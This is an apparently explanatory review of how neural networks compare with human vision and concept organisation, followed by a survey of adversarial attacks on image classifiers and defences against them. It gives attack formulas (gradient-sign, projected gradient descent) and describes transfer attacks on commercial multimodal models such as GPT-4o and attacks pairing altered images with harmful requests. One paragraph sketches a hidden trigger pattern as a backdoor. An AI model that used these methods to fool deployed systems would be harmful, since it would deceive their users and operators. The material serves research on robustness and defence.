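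Kappa is so noisy that 80 images are too few to show which models make the most human-like errors. The people also saw each silhouette only briefly, while the models had no such limit. And in 2021, silhouettes were already one of the five image types on which more accurate networks made more human-like errors. Still, the result is strong evidence that neural networks can have a human pattern of errors, and it shows that high accuracy does not guarantee one.

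Athreya and Malladi also had the same models pick the odd one out among coloured marks and among photographs of objects, and count the colours in a chart. Models that did well on one task often did poorly on another, and their rankings on different tasks were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.15 to 0.62).

### Results that depend on the chosen images

Altering a cue and measuring the effect gives good evidence of what drives a network's decisions on the images tested, but much weaker evidence about images unlike them. Even the choice among similar images can reverse a result. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs in steps until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 71 percentage points on average, while the algorithms' success fell by only 14. They concluded that human vision uses features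 that the algorithms lacked, but they had chosen the images by looking for the point where people failed. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that when the images were chosen by where a network failed, the network's success fell sharply at the last step and people's fell only a little.

Networks trained to resist adversarial examples can behave very differently on different sets of images. In the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, the networks with the most of this training had some of the highest shape biases, which seemed to bring them closer to people. Yet they coped worse with random distortions, and rotating the images by 90 degrees reduced their accuracy by 50%. On the newer images of Kim and colleagues, the same kind of training had no significant effect on shape bias. Imagen, despite a shape bias of 99%, was considerably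 worse than people at recognising rotated objects.

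## Comparisons of how networks and people organise concepts

People know that a cat is more like a lion than like a sofa. Accuracy scores and counts of shared errors don't show whether a network has learned relations of this kind. To find out, researchers ask people how similar things are and compare their answers with the similarities in a model's internal representations. Representational alignment is how closely the two match.

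### The odd-one-out task

In the most common experiment, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The experimenters don't say what kind of likeness counts, and the choice depends on which objects are shown together. Given a cat, a lion and a sofa, people pick the sofa, but given a cat, a lion and a goldfish, they might pick the lion, because the other two are pets. The experimenters measure how similar people find two objects by the share of trials in which people keep them together, across many different third objects.

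A program can turn a large set of these choices into a map of the concepts. It gives each object a score on each of several dimensions, and counts two objects as similar if they score highly on the same ones. If x_id is the score of object i on dimension d, the similarity of objects i and j is

s_ij = Σ_d x_id x_jd.

The predicted probability that a participant keeps i and j together and rejects k is

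exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)).

On an invented map with two dimensions, "animal" and "found at home", a cat scores (2, 1), a lion (2, 0) and a sofa (0, 2). The similarities are 4 for cat and lion, 2 for cat and sofa, and 0 for lion and sofa, so the formula predicts that 87% of participants will reject the sofa, 12% the lion and 2% the cat.

The program starts with random scores and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. No score may be negative, and a penalty pushes most scores towards zero. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, explain that the ban on negative scores stops dimensions from cancelling each other out, and that the penalty is there because most objects have only a few characteristic properties. The program finds the dimensions itself,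 and people name them afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on each.

### Maps from people, ChatGPT and Gemini

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 1,854 everyday objects. These can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the comparison used a sample of 4.7 million that 12,340 people had already judged online. The researchers gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs. Both models are now several generations old. For people and for both models, the predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions, and the researchers kept 66 for each.

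| | People | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices by the same source that the map predicted | 64.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 67.2% | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Objects the map placed in the right one of 18 categories | 87.1% | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Dimensions strongly correlated with a human dimension | – | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 |
| Dimensions needed per object for 95–99% of the map's performance | 7–13 | 3–8 | 2–10 |

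The human noise ceiling is the best score a model could get at predicting people's answers, given how much people disagree. The models have noise ceilings too, because their answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

By a looser standard of correlation, people and both models shared 38 of the 66 dimensions, including those for animals, food and vehicles. The human map also had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things. ChatGPT's map had none for colour or shape, and Gemini's had some for shape but none for particular colours. The models divided some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables or headwear. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap when they compared models' and people's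 ratings of about 4,400 words.

Du and colleagues then compared the maps with brain scans of people looking at photographs, to check whether pictures that were close together on a map also produced similar brain activity. By this measure, Gemini's map did about 85% as well as the human map, and ChatGPT's about 60%. The match was closest in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

However, a model can match these areas without processing images as people do. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, gave written descriptions of 906 photographs to language models trained only on text. The numbers these models computed predicted activity in the same kinds of brain area almost as well as those vision networks computed from the photographs. Activity there probably reflects what a picture contains,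 which a caption can convey.

Two systems can also pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Mahner and colleagues built maps for people and for VGG-16, an older image classifier, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the two sets of similarities. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether something is food. More of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, or a mixture such as "green and organic". In a sizable fraction of the choices on which they agreed, people and the network relied on quite different dimensions.

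### Relations between distant categories

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) argue that vision networks capture the similarities among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, better than broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. They tested this with three kinds of image triplet: three images from very different categories, three from the same category, and two from one category with the odd one out from another. The table shows how often networks gave the answer that most people gave, before and after a correction the researchers devised.

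| Images in the triplet | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| One category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A network can score above the last column because it only has to match the majority, which individual people often don't. A network trained as a classifier had the lowest score in the table, 36% on very different categories, which is barely better than guessing. Another classifier had the highest score, 94%, on finding the image from a different category. Their training may explain the contrast, since the usual loss rewards a network for separating lizards from ferns but not for placing lizards nearer to fish than to ferns. One classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or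 backgrounds.

To correct this, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a simple transformation of a large vision network's internal representations to the human odd-one-out choices. This "teacher" predicted 61.7% of choices it had not been fitted to, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. They used it to generate judgments, expressed as probabilities, for many triplets of ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce them. After this training, the networks represented lizards as more similar to other animals. On triplets from very different categories, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and the time people took to answer also rose, from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

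The corrected networks also did better on other tasks. When they had to learn new categories from one labelled image each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. They did better when the test images showed different subtypes of a category from the training images, and their accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult web photographs, rose by as much as 9.5 points. Organising concepts as people do therefore seems to help networks recognise new things, and ordinary training had not fully produced this organisation. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well on the triplets as the better uncorrected networks, or only slightly better.

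### Similarity that depends on context

Even a corrected network has one fixed position for each image, whereas people's sense of similarity shifts with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context chose the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People who judged the pictures against a photograph of a deer chose the canoe.

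Born and colleagues added a component that uses the context picture to change how much each direction in the network's map counts towards similarity. It improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15% over a version that ignored context, and it helped both the original networks and those that Muttenthaler and colleagues had corrected. A network can therefore fail to match human judgments even when it has the relevant information, because it weights that information wrongly for the context.

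### Category boundaries and typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models represent how typical each member of a category is, as well as the category's boundaries. They digitised ratings from three classic experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's, which together covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then took the vectors (lists of numbers) that more than 40 models use to represent the words, and used a program to group items with similar vectors.

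The groups resembled the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as models a hundred times larger did.

If a model represents a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, its vector for "bird" should be closer to its vector for "robin" than to its vector for "penguin". For most modern text-generating models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.15. BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best tended to match these ratings less closely than the input layer did.

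Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. Their evidence is a score that penalises groups whose members have widely spread vectors, on which the models' groups do better than the human categories. But the program that formed the models' groups works by minimising that same spread, so some of the advantage is built into the comparison.

The vectors may also understate how well a model's answers match human judgments. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts images. Similarities based on its odd-one-out answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while those based on its internal vectors had a correlation of only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. In 2023, *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4* reported that GPT-4's estimates of how typical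 a book was of its genre, or a tweet of a political party, agreed with human ratings at least as well as those of the best earlier method. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models like GPT-4, because their method needs access to the vectors. Their evidence is therefore stronger on how open models arrange words internally than on whether leading models can identify robins as typical birds.

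Studies from 2026 that asked models for ratings also found uneven agreement with people. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), 20 people and five models rated 766 words. Larger models organised the words more like people did, but the improvement varied across dimensions of meaning. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' ratings of 240 sentences for qualities such as sarcasm and humour. The ratings were close, but the pattern of similarities among the sentences differed, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. Model size made little difference to that pattern across three Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters.

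### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A network might organise the world as people do because the world itself favours certain concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth called this the natural abstraction hypothesis in a 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and divided it into three claims.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than a full description contains everything that matters to things far away. For example, the force a gas exerts on a piston depends on the gas's pressure and hardly at all on the position of each molecule. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learning systems end up with approximately the same summaries. If all three are true, a network could acquire something close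 to the human concept of a tree, even without labelled examples, because trees are a good way to summarise part of the world.

The similarity experiments hardly test abstractability. Sixty-six numbers per object are enough to predict most odd-one-out choices, but they summarise judgments about the objects, not the objects' physical effects. The results on human-compatibility are mixed, since Du and colleagues found many dimensions shared by humans and models, but also human dimensions that the models lacked.

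Convergence has the most supporting evidence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews experiments in which systems trained separately on text, images or sound developed similar internal arrangements. In one, researchers matched a vision network's categories to a language model's using only the similarities between categories within each model, with no examples of which picture went with which word. They achieved up to 100% accuracy with ten categories. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the concepts language models infer from descriptions converge on a shared structure, which predicts human judgments.

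But the convergence is incomplete. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained with different objectives arranged the same images quite differently. The arrangements became much more alike after all the networks learned from the same source of human judgments.

How a network has to use its concepts may also affect how it organises them. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026), Demircan, Binz and colleagues trained a model on thousands of small tasks, each of which required it to infer an unstated concept from a short sequence of images. This brought the representations of four vision networks closer to human similarity judgments, even though the training used none of those judgments. Training on the same tasks without having to infer the concept each time usually helped less, and so did tasks based on textures and parts of objects. Different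 learners might therefore converge on human concepts only if they face similar demands. The tasks still reflected human influence, because the researchers took the concepts from CLIP, which had learned from captions that people wrote.

Ramidi and Scharp raise this problem for the evidence as a whole. People took the photographs, wrote the text and chose what to record, so systems trained on such data might agree because their data all came from people. The shared structure could also come from the training algorithms, or from conditions particular to human life on Earth.

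### Concepts inside networks

A system that learned without human examples makes a better test. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess from only the rules by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players use, such as king safety and threats of checkmate. For each concept, they fitted a simple formula to predict the concept's value in a given position from the network's internal activity, and they repeated this at different layers and stages of training. Many of the concepts became much easier to predict as training went on.

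The AlphaZero result supports convergence in a small, rule-bound world where people and the program pursue the same goal. It doesn't prove that AlphaZero chose moves by using these concepts, because a formula can extract information that the network doesn't use. The search also focused mostly on concepts that people had already named, so it couldn't show how many others AlphaZero had learned.

Such formulas combine the activity of many neurons, the network's individual units. On the standard account, single neurons are hard to interpret because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition, so each neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges this view. It estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model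 have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a related finding, that a neuron rarely contributes to two unrelated concepts at once. The claims differ slightly, since a neuron with one function in some texts and an unrelated function in others would fit Anthropic's finding but count against Cammarata's.

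If most neurons do have one main function, it should become easier to check which concepts a network has. But a function that people can name may still not match the concept they name it after. Mahner and colleagues found this in a dimension of VGG-16's map that looked like "animal". Standard tools for interpreting networks supported labels of this kind, because the image regions that drove a dimension, and artificial images made to score highly on it, generally fitted its name. The "animal" label fitted the strongest examples, but the comparison with people showed that some animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while cages and wire mesh scored high.

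### Inputs outside the comparison

All these comparisons use ordinary items, mostly common words and clear photographs of familiar objects. Two systems can agree on such items and still differ on others. Suppose a network agrees with people on all 4.7 million triplets, and someone then adds a rule that makes it treat any image containing a certain faint pattern of pixels as a truck. None of the test photographs contains the pattern, so the network's answers, map and alignment score would stay the same. But an attacker who knew about the pattern could add it to any photograph of a cat, and the network would treat the image as a truck.

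A network can have similar weaknesses without anyone deliberately adding such a rule. *MAME*, a 2026 study of how people and networks perceive altered images, reports that the two agree well on high-level features but not on low-level processing, the early stages that respond to fine detail. Similarity judgments about whole objects mostly test the high-level features. The improvement that Muttenthaler and colleagues found on ImageNet-A doesn't rule out such weaknesses either, because no attacker was searching for the corrected networks' mistakes.

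## Attacks on image classifiers and the record of defences

In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered images specifically to fool the network they were testing, which none of the experiments described so far did. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reports that they succeeded with every image they tried, using changes that people could hardly see. After one such change, AlexNet labelled a school bus an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or had been trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

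### How the attacks work

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead leave the weights alone and adjust the pixels to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described the simplest version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the gradient-sign step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. In the best-known example of this attack, a step of about 0.007 of the brightness range changed a network's classification from "panda", at 58% confidence, to "gibbon", at 99%.

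Some arithmetic shows how such small changes add up. Suppose a classifier computes a score for "cat" by multiplying each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding the results. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Let the weights have an average size of 0.001, ignoring their signs. If the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 4/255, and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount, the score falls by

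150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4.

In a simple two-label classifier, that is enough to cut the probability of "cat" from 90% to 46%, because all 150,528 changes push the score the same way. If each value instead moved by 4/255 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.006.

Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how much of their vulnerability this arithmetic explains. It also means that the best direction changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent, the standard stronger attack, therefore takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If δ_t is the total change after t steps and α is the size of a step, then

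δ_(t+1) = proj(δ_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ_t), y))),

where "proj" trims any pixel change that has grown larger than ε. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, starting from a small random change.

Both methods require access to the network's weights. An attacker without that access can often make adversarial examples for another network and use them on the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that examples made in a single step carried over to other networks somewhat better than those made in several steps.

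### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, the most successful defence so far, trains a model on attacked versions of its own training examples. Madry and colleagues put it in its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). If θ stands for the network's weights, the aim is to find

min over θ of the mean of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

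The part in brackets is the worst-case loss an attacker can cause on one image, and the outer part is ordinary training to reduce that loss. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. It has to repeat the attack at every update because the new weights have different weaknesses. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each update take about nine times as much computation.

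Adversarial training can produce misleading results when the attack used to generate the training images is weak. Kurakin and colleagues, who extended the method to ImageNet, found that some of their models classified attacked images more accurately than the originals. The attack had used each image's true label to decide how to change the pixels, and the models had learned to recognise patterns in the changes that revealed the label.

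Madry and colleagues used a multi-step attack, and their network has held up much better. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 44.0% at the dataset's usual budget of 8/255. An ordinary network with the same kind of design gets 94.8% of unaltered images right and 0.0% of attacked ones.

### Defences that hid their gradients

Many other defences looked successful only because they made the gradient useless to an attacker. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels before the network processes it. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, because a slightly larger change can push many pixels over a rounding threshold. An attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when calculating the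 gradient, by attacking a similar undefended network, or by random search.

Researchers call this gradient masking. Talluri's review of robustness testing, *AUTO-ART* (2026), traces how often it has misled them. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues wholly or partly defeated seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2020 Croce and Hein put together AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one uses random search without gradients. They ran it on more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

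AutoAttack became the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence, and publish the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. Of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 list, four now have a robust accuracy below 2%.

Adaptive attacks have reduced several models' accuracy below the figures measured with AutoAttack. The model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 75.3%, uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal activity of an adversarially trained network. An attack that replaced this step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients reduced the model's accuracy to 73.1%. Adversarial examples made for the network underlying a 2021 defence reduced that defence's accuracy from 71.3% to 64.2%.

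Defences that use randomness are especially hard to evaluate. Diffusion purification, for example, adds noise to each incoming image and then uses an image generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Talluri recounts that this defence failed once researchers correctly calculated gradients through the generator and sampled its random behaviour.

For defences without such complications, AutoAttack seems close to the limit of current methods. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran a large pool of attacks on 30 models and recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. On a scale where 100% means matching the whole pool, AutoAttack scored at least 98% on every model when the budget limited the largest change to any pixel value, as it usually does. The comparison can't rule out adversarial examples that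 every attack in the pool missed.

A leaderboard reports robust accuracy at only one perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues varied the budget and found that all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking. A small difference between two models at a budget of 4/255 therefore doesn't show which is more robust in general.

### The record since 2018

For each year, the table gives the highest robust accuracy among that year's published models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, and the same model's accuracy on unaltered images. The figures take adaptive attacks into account.

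| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 91.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

Just over half of the total gain came in the first year. Larger training sets account for much of the progress since then. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the current leading model on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. An attacker can still make the model mislabel more than a quarter of the test images, even though these are tiny pictures in just ten categories.

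On ImageNet, the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench is 62.1%, at a budget of 4/255. That model also uses MeanSparse, so an adaptive attack might lower its score too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% for a billion-parameter network trained on a dataset of a billion images.

Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for all 186 robust models in four of RobustBench's test settings by comparing them with ordinary models from public rankings. The table shows the average loss for the ten most robust models in each setting. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

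| Test setting | Accuracy on unaltered images | Points below the median ordinary model | Points below the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on the largest pixel change | 93.7% | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the overall change | 93.8% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, limit on the largest pixel change | 74.9% | 15.1 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, limit on the largest pixel change | 77.9% | 4.6 | 13.1 |

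On CIFAR-10, the median ordinary model gets 1.3% of the images wrong and these robust models get 6.3% wrong, so the loss of five points means almost five times as many errors.

Adversarial training accounts for only part of the difference, because many robust models use older designs than the best ordinary ones. Bunzel therefore compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same design where figures existed. The average accuracy loss across all such robust models, not just the top ten, was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with a limit on the largest pixel change, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can reduce this loss. One such system on RobustBench correctly classifies 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and has a robust accuracy of 69.7%.

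### Scaling and the human ceiling

If larger networks and datasets made models more robust, still larger ones might solve the problem. To estimate how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. In its simplest form, for perfectly realistic synthetic images, it is

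L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where L is the loss under attack, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain even if both were infinitely large, and the fitted value was well above zero. It implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%.

The formula also predicts very slow progress towards that level. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record-setting model took a little over 10^21, so the estimate extends the observed trend by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes that training methods do not improve. The formula was more useful close to the observed data. It showed that the previous record-holder was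 too large for the amount of data it had learned from, and a network less than a third of its size beat it by a point with the same amount of computation.

They then tested whether people would also fall short of 100%. AutoAttack had made their best model mislabel 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team tried to classify these attacked images. On average they were right about 64% of the time, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the limit the formula predicted.

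Part of the explanation is that some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because too few of the three people and GPT-4 could identify the original category. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so a picture labelled "horse" might look convincingly like some other animal. Invalid images are not adversarial examples as defined earlier, since a person would not give the original answer either, but the benchmark still counts them as errors. Excluding them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

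The human figure is rough because it comes from only three researchers, all familiar with the project, and the images had been altered to fool a network rather than people. However, the invalid images show that a perturbation budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures, so no model should be expected to score 100%. Invalid images account for less than a third of the model's errors, and on the valid images people still score 17 points higher than the model.

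The leaderboard has changed little since then, and Bunzel notes that none of its models is newer than 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of the usual size, without training on any attacked images. The network is made of simulated oscillators that influence their neighbours, which may pull an altered part of an image back into agreement with the rest. Before learning the labels, it learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Without this preliminary training, the oscillator network reached 65.0%. An ordinary network with the same preliminary training had almost no robustness.

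The 76.6% cannot be compared directly with RobustBench's figures, because the oscillators start in random states and the researchers used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. A form of diffusion purification scored 71.3% on the same test, and defences of that kind later failed under better attacks. Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for gradient masking, including attacks that use no gradients. But given the history of randomised defences, the result will be more convincing if it survives adaptive attacks by other researchers. The network was also less accurate on unaltered images than the largest adversarially trained models.

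### Proofs of robustness

Mathematical proofs avoid the problem of weak attacks. For some networks, a program can calculate limits on how much any change within the budget could move each label's score, and so prove that the answer stays the same. RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.2%. Attacks have reduced its measured robust accuracy to 32.6%, so the true value lies between the two. But the network classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly.

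Another method, randomised smoothing, works with larger networks. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and returns the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading answer has probability p, greater than one half, then no change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers changes up to 0.64. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, that is less than half a step per pixel value on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

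Proofs of robustness depend on the software that produces them, and Talluri cites a recent benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs. A proof also covers only the kind of change it was designed for, so a guarantee against small brightness changes does not cover rotations.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

Adversarial training has the same limitation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) took networks trained against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 4/255. They attacked these networks under a different rule, which limited the sum of all the changes to 75 but let the attacker concentrate them on a few pixels. That sum is about 3% of the total change the original rule allows, but it is enough to turn 75 values from fully dark to fully bright.

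One network's robust accuracy was 44.4% under the first rule, which it had been trained for, and 21.8% under the second. Another network, trained with the paper's own method, scored 47.2% and 29.2%. The comparison is partly arbitrary, because a total smaller than 75 would have produced higher scores. But the two networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, and their robust accuracy differed by less than 3 points under the first rule and more than 7 under the second. Testing against one kind of attack can therefore miss large differences in robustness to another.

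The results are worse when an attacker can choose among many methods. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could use whichever attack worked best, the models did worse than random guessing. Training at larger scale seems to help. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that its models, which were also trained against only one kind of change, beat the best earlier results on two other kinds by about 13 and 14 points.

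### Models that combine images and language

General-purpose models that accept images usually process them with a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers that the language model uses alongside the text. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5, an open model whose encoder is CLIP. The model's performance at describing images and answering questions about them fell to near zero when the images were altered.

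Much of the weakness came from the encoder. Malik and colleagues replaced CLIP with encoders trained adversarially on a very large collection of captioned images. Under strong attack, the resulting models were 11.7 percentage points more accurate at answering questions than models using earlier robust versions of CLIP. They also produced much less toxic text when an attacker combined an altered image with a harmful request, although nobody had trained them to resist this. Adversarial training of the whole system added another 4.3 points when it started from a robust encoder, but made the model worse on both altered and unaltered images when it started from ordinary CLIP.

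Applying strong random changes to each picture before the model processed it also raised the ordinary model's performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models. However, the attacker in these tests did not know about the random changes, and an attack designed for them might defeat this defence, as happened with diffusion purification.

Some leading commercial models, which are much larger and newer than LLaVA-1.5, have failed similar tests. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, using images altered with the help of other, openly available networks. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so the figure may not apply to late-2026 systems.

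o1 reasons at length before it answers, so reasoning alone did not protect it from those images. It may still help against other attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers at OpenAI let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, and found that a variety of attacks, most of them in text, succeeded less often. In many cases the success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions.

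Longer reasoning probably helps less when the attack is in the image. Malik and colleagues found that the damage occurs mainly in the vision encoder, before the language model receives anything. If the encoder has represented a cat as a truck, the language model can identify a truck on a sofa as odd, but it may have little information left for recovering the cat. Consistent with this, Kelly and colleagues found that reducing a model's reasoning effort hardly affected its score on questions about unaltered images.

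## Adversarial images shown to people and animals

By definition, the alteration in an adversarial example doesn't change the answer a person would give. For years researchers mostly assumed that people were immune to such alterations, and few tested that assumption. If the alterations have no effect on people, networks may be classifying by something that plays no part in human concepts. But if they push people's answers in the same direction as the networks' answers, though more weakly, people and networks may differ only in degree.

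### Brief glimpses

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of whether images made to fool networks also fool people. Nobody can calculate gradients through a brain, so the researchers altered each picture to fool ten networks at once. Changes that fool many networks are more likely to work on a new one. They also added a layer to the networks that imitated the eye by blurring the picture away from the centre of gaze. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 0.06 seconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

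The changes were as large as 32/255 per pixel value, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they would generally still have named the original category. An answer therefore counted as a mistake if it differed from that category.

To check whether altered pictures cause mistakes just because they are harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures with the same pattern of changes flipped upside down. These pictures had almost no effect on networks, and people made fewer mistakes with them than with the real adversarial images. In another test, neither of the two answers was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target category (here, "dog") more than half the time for all three pairs of categories.

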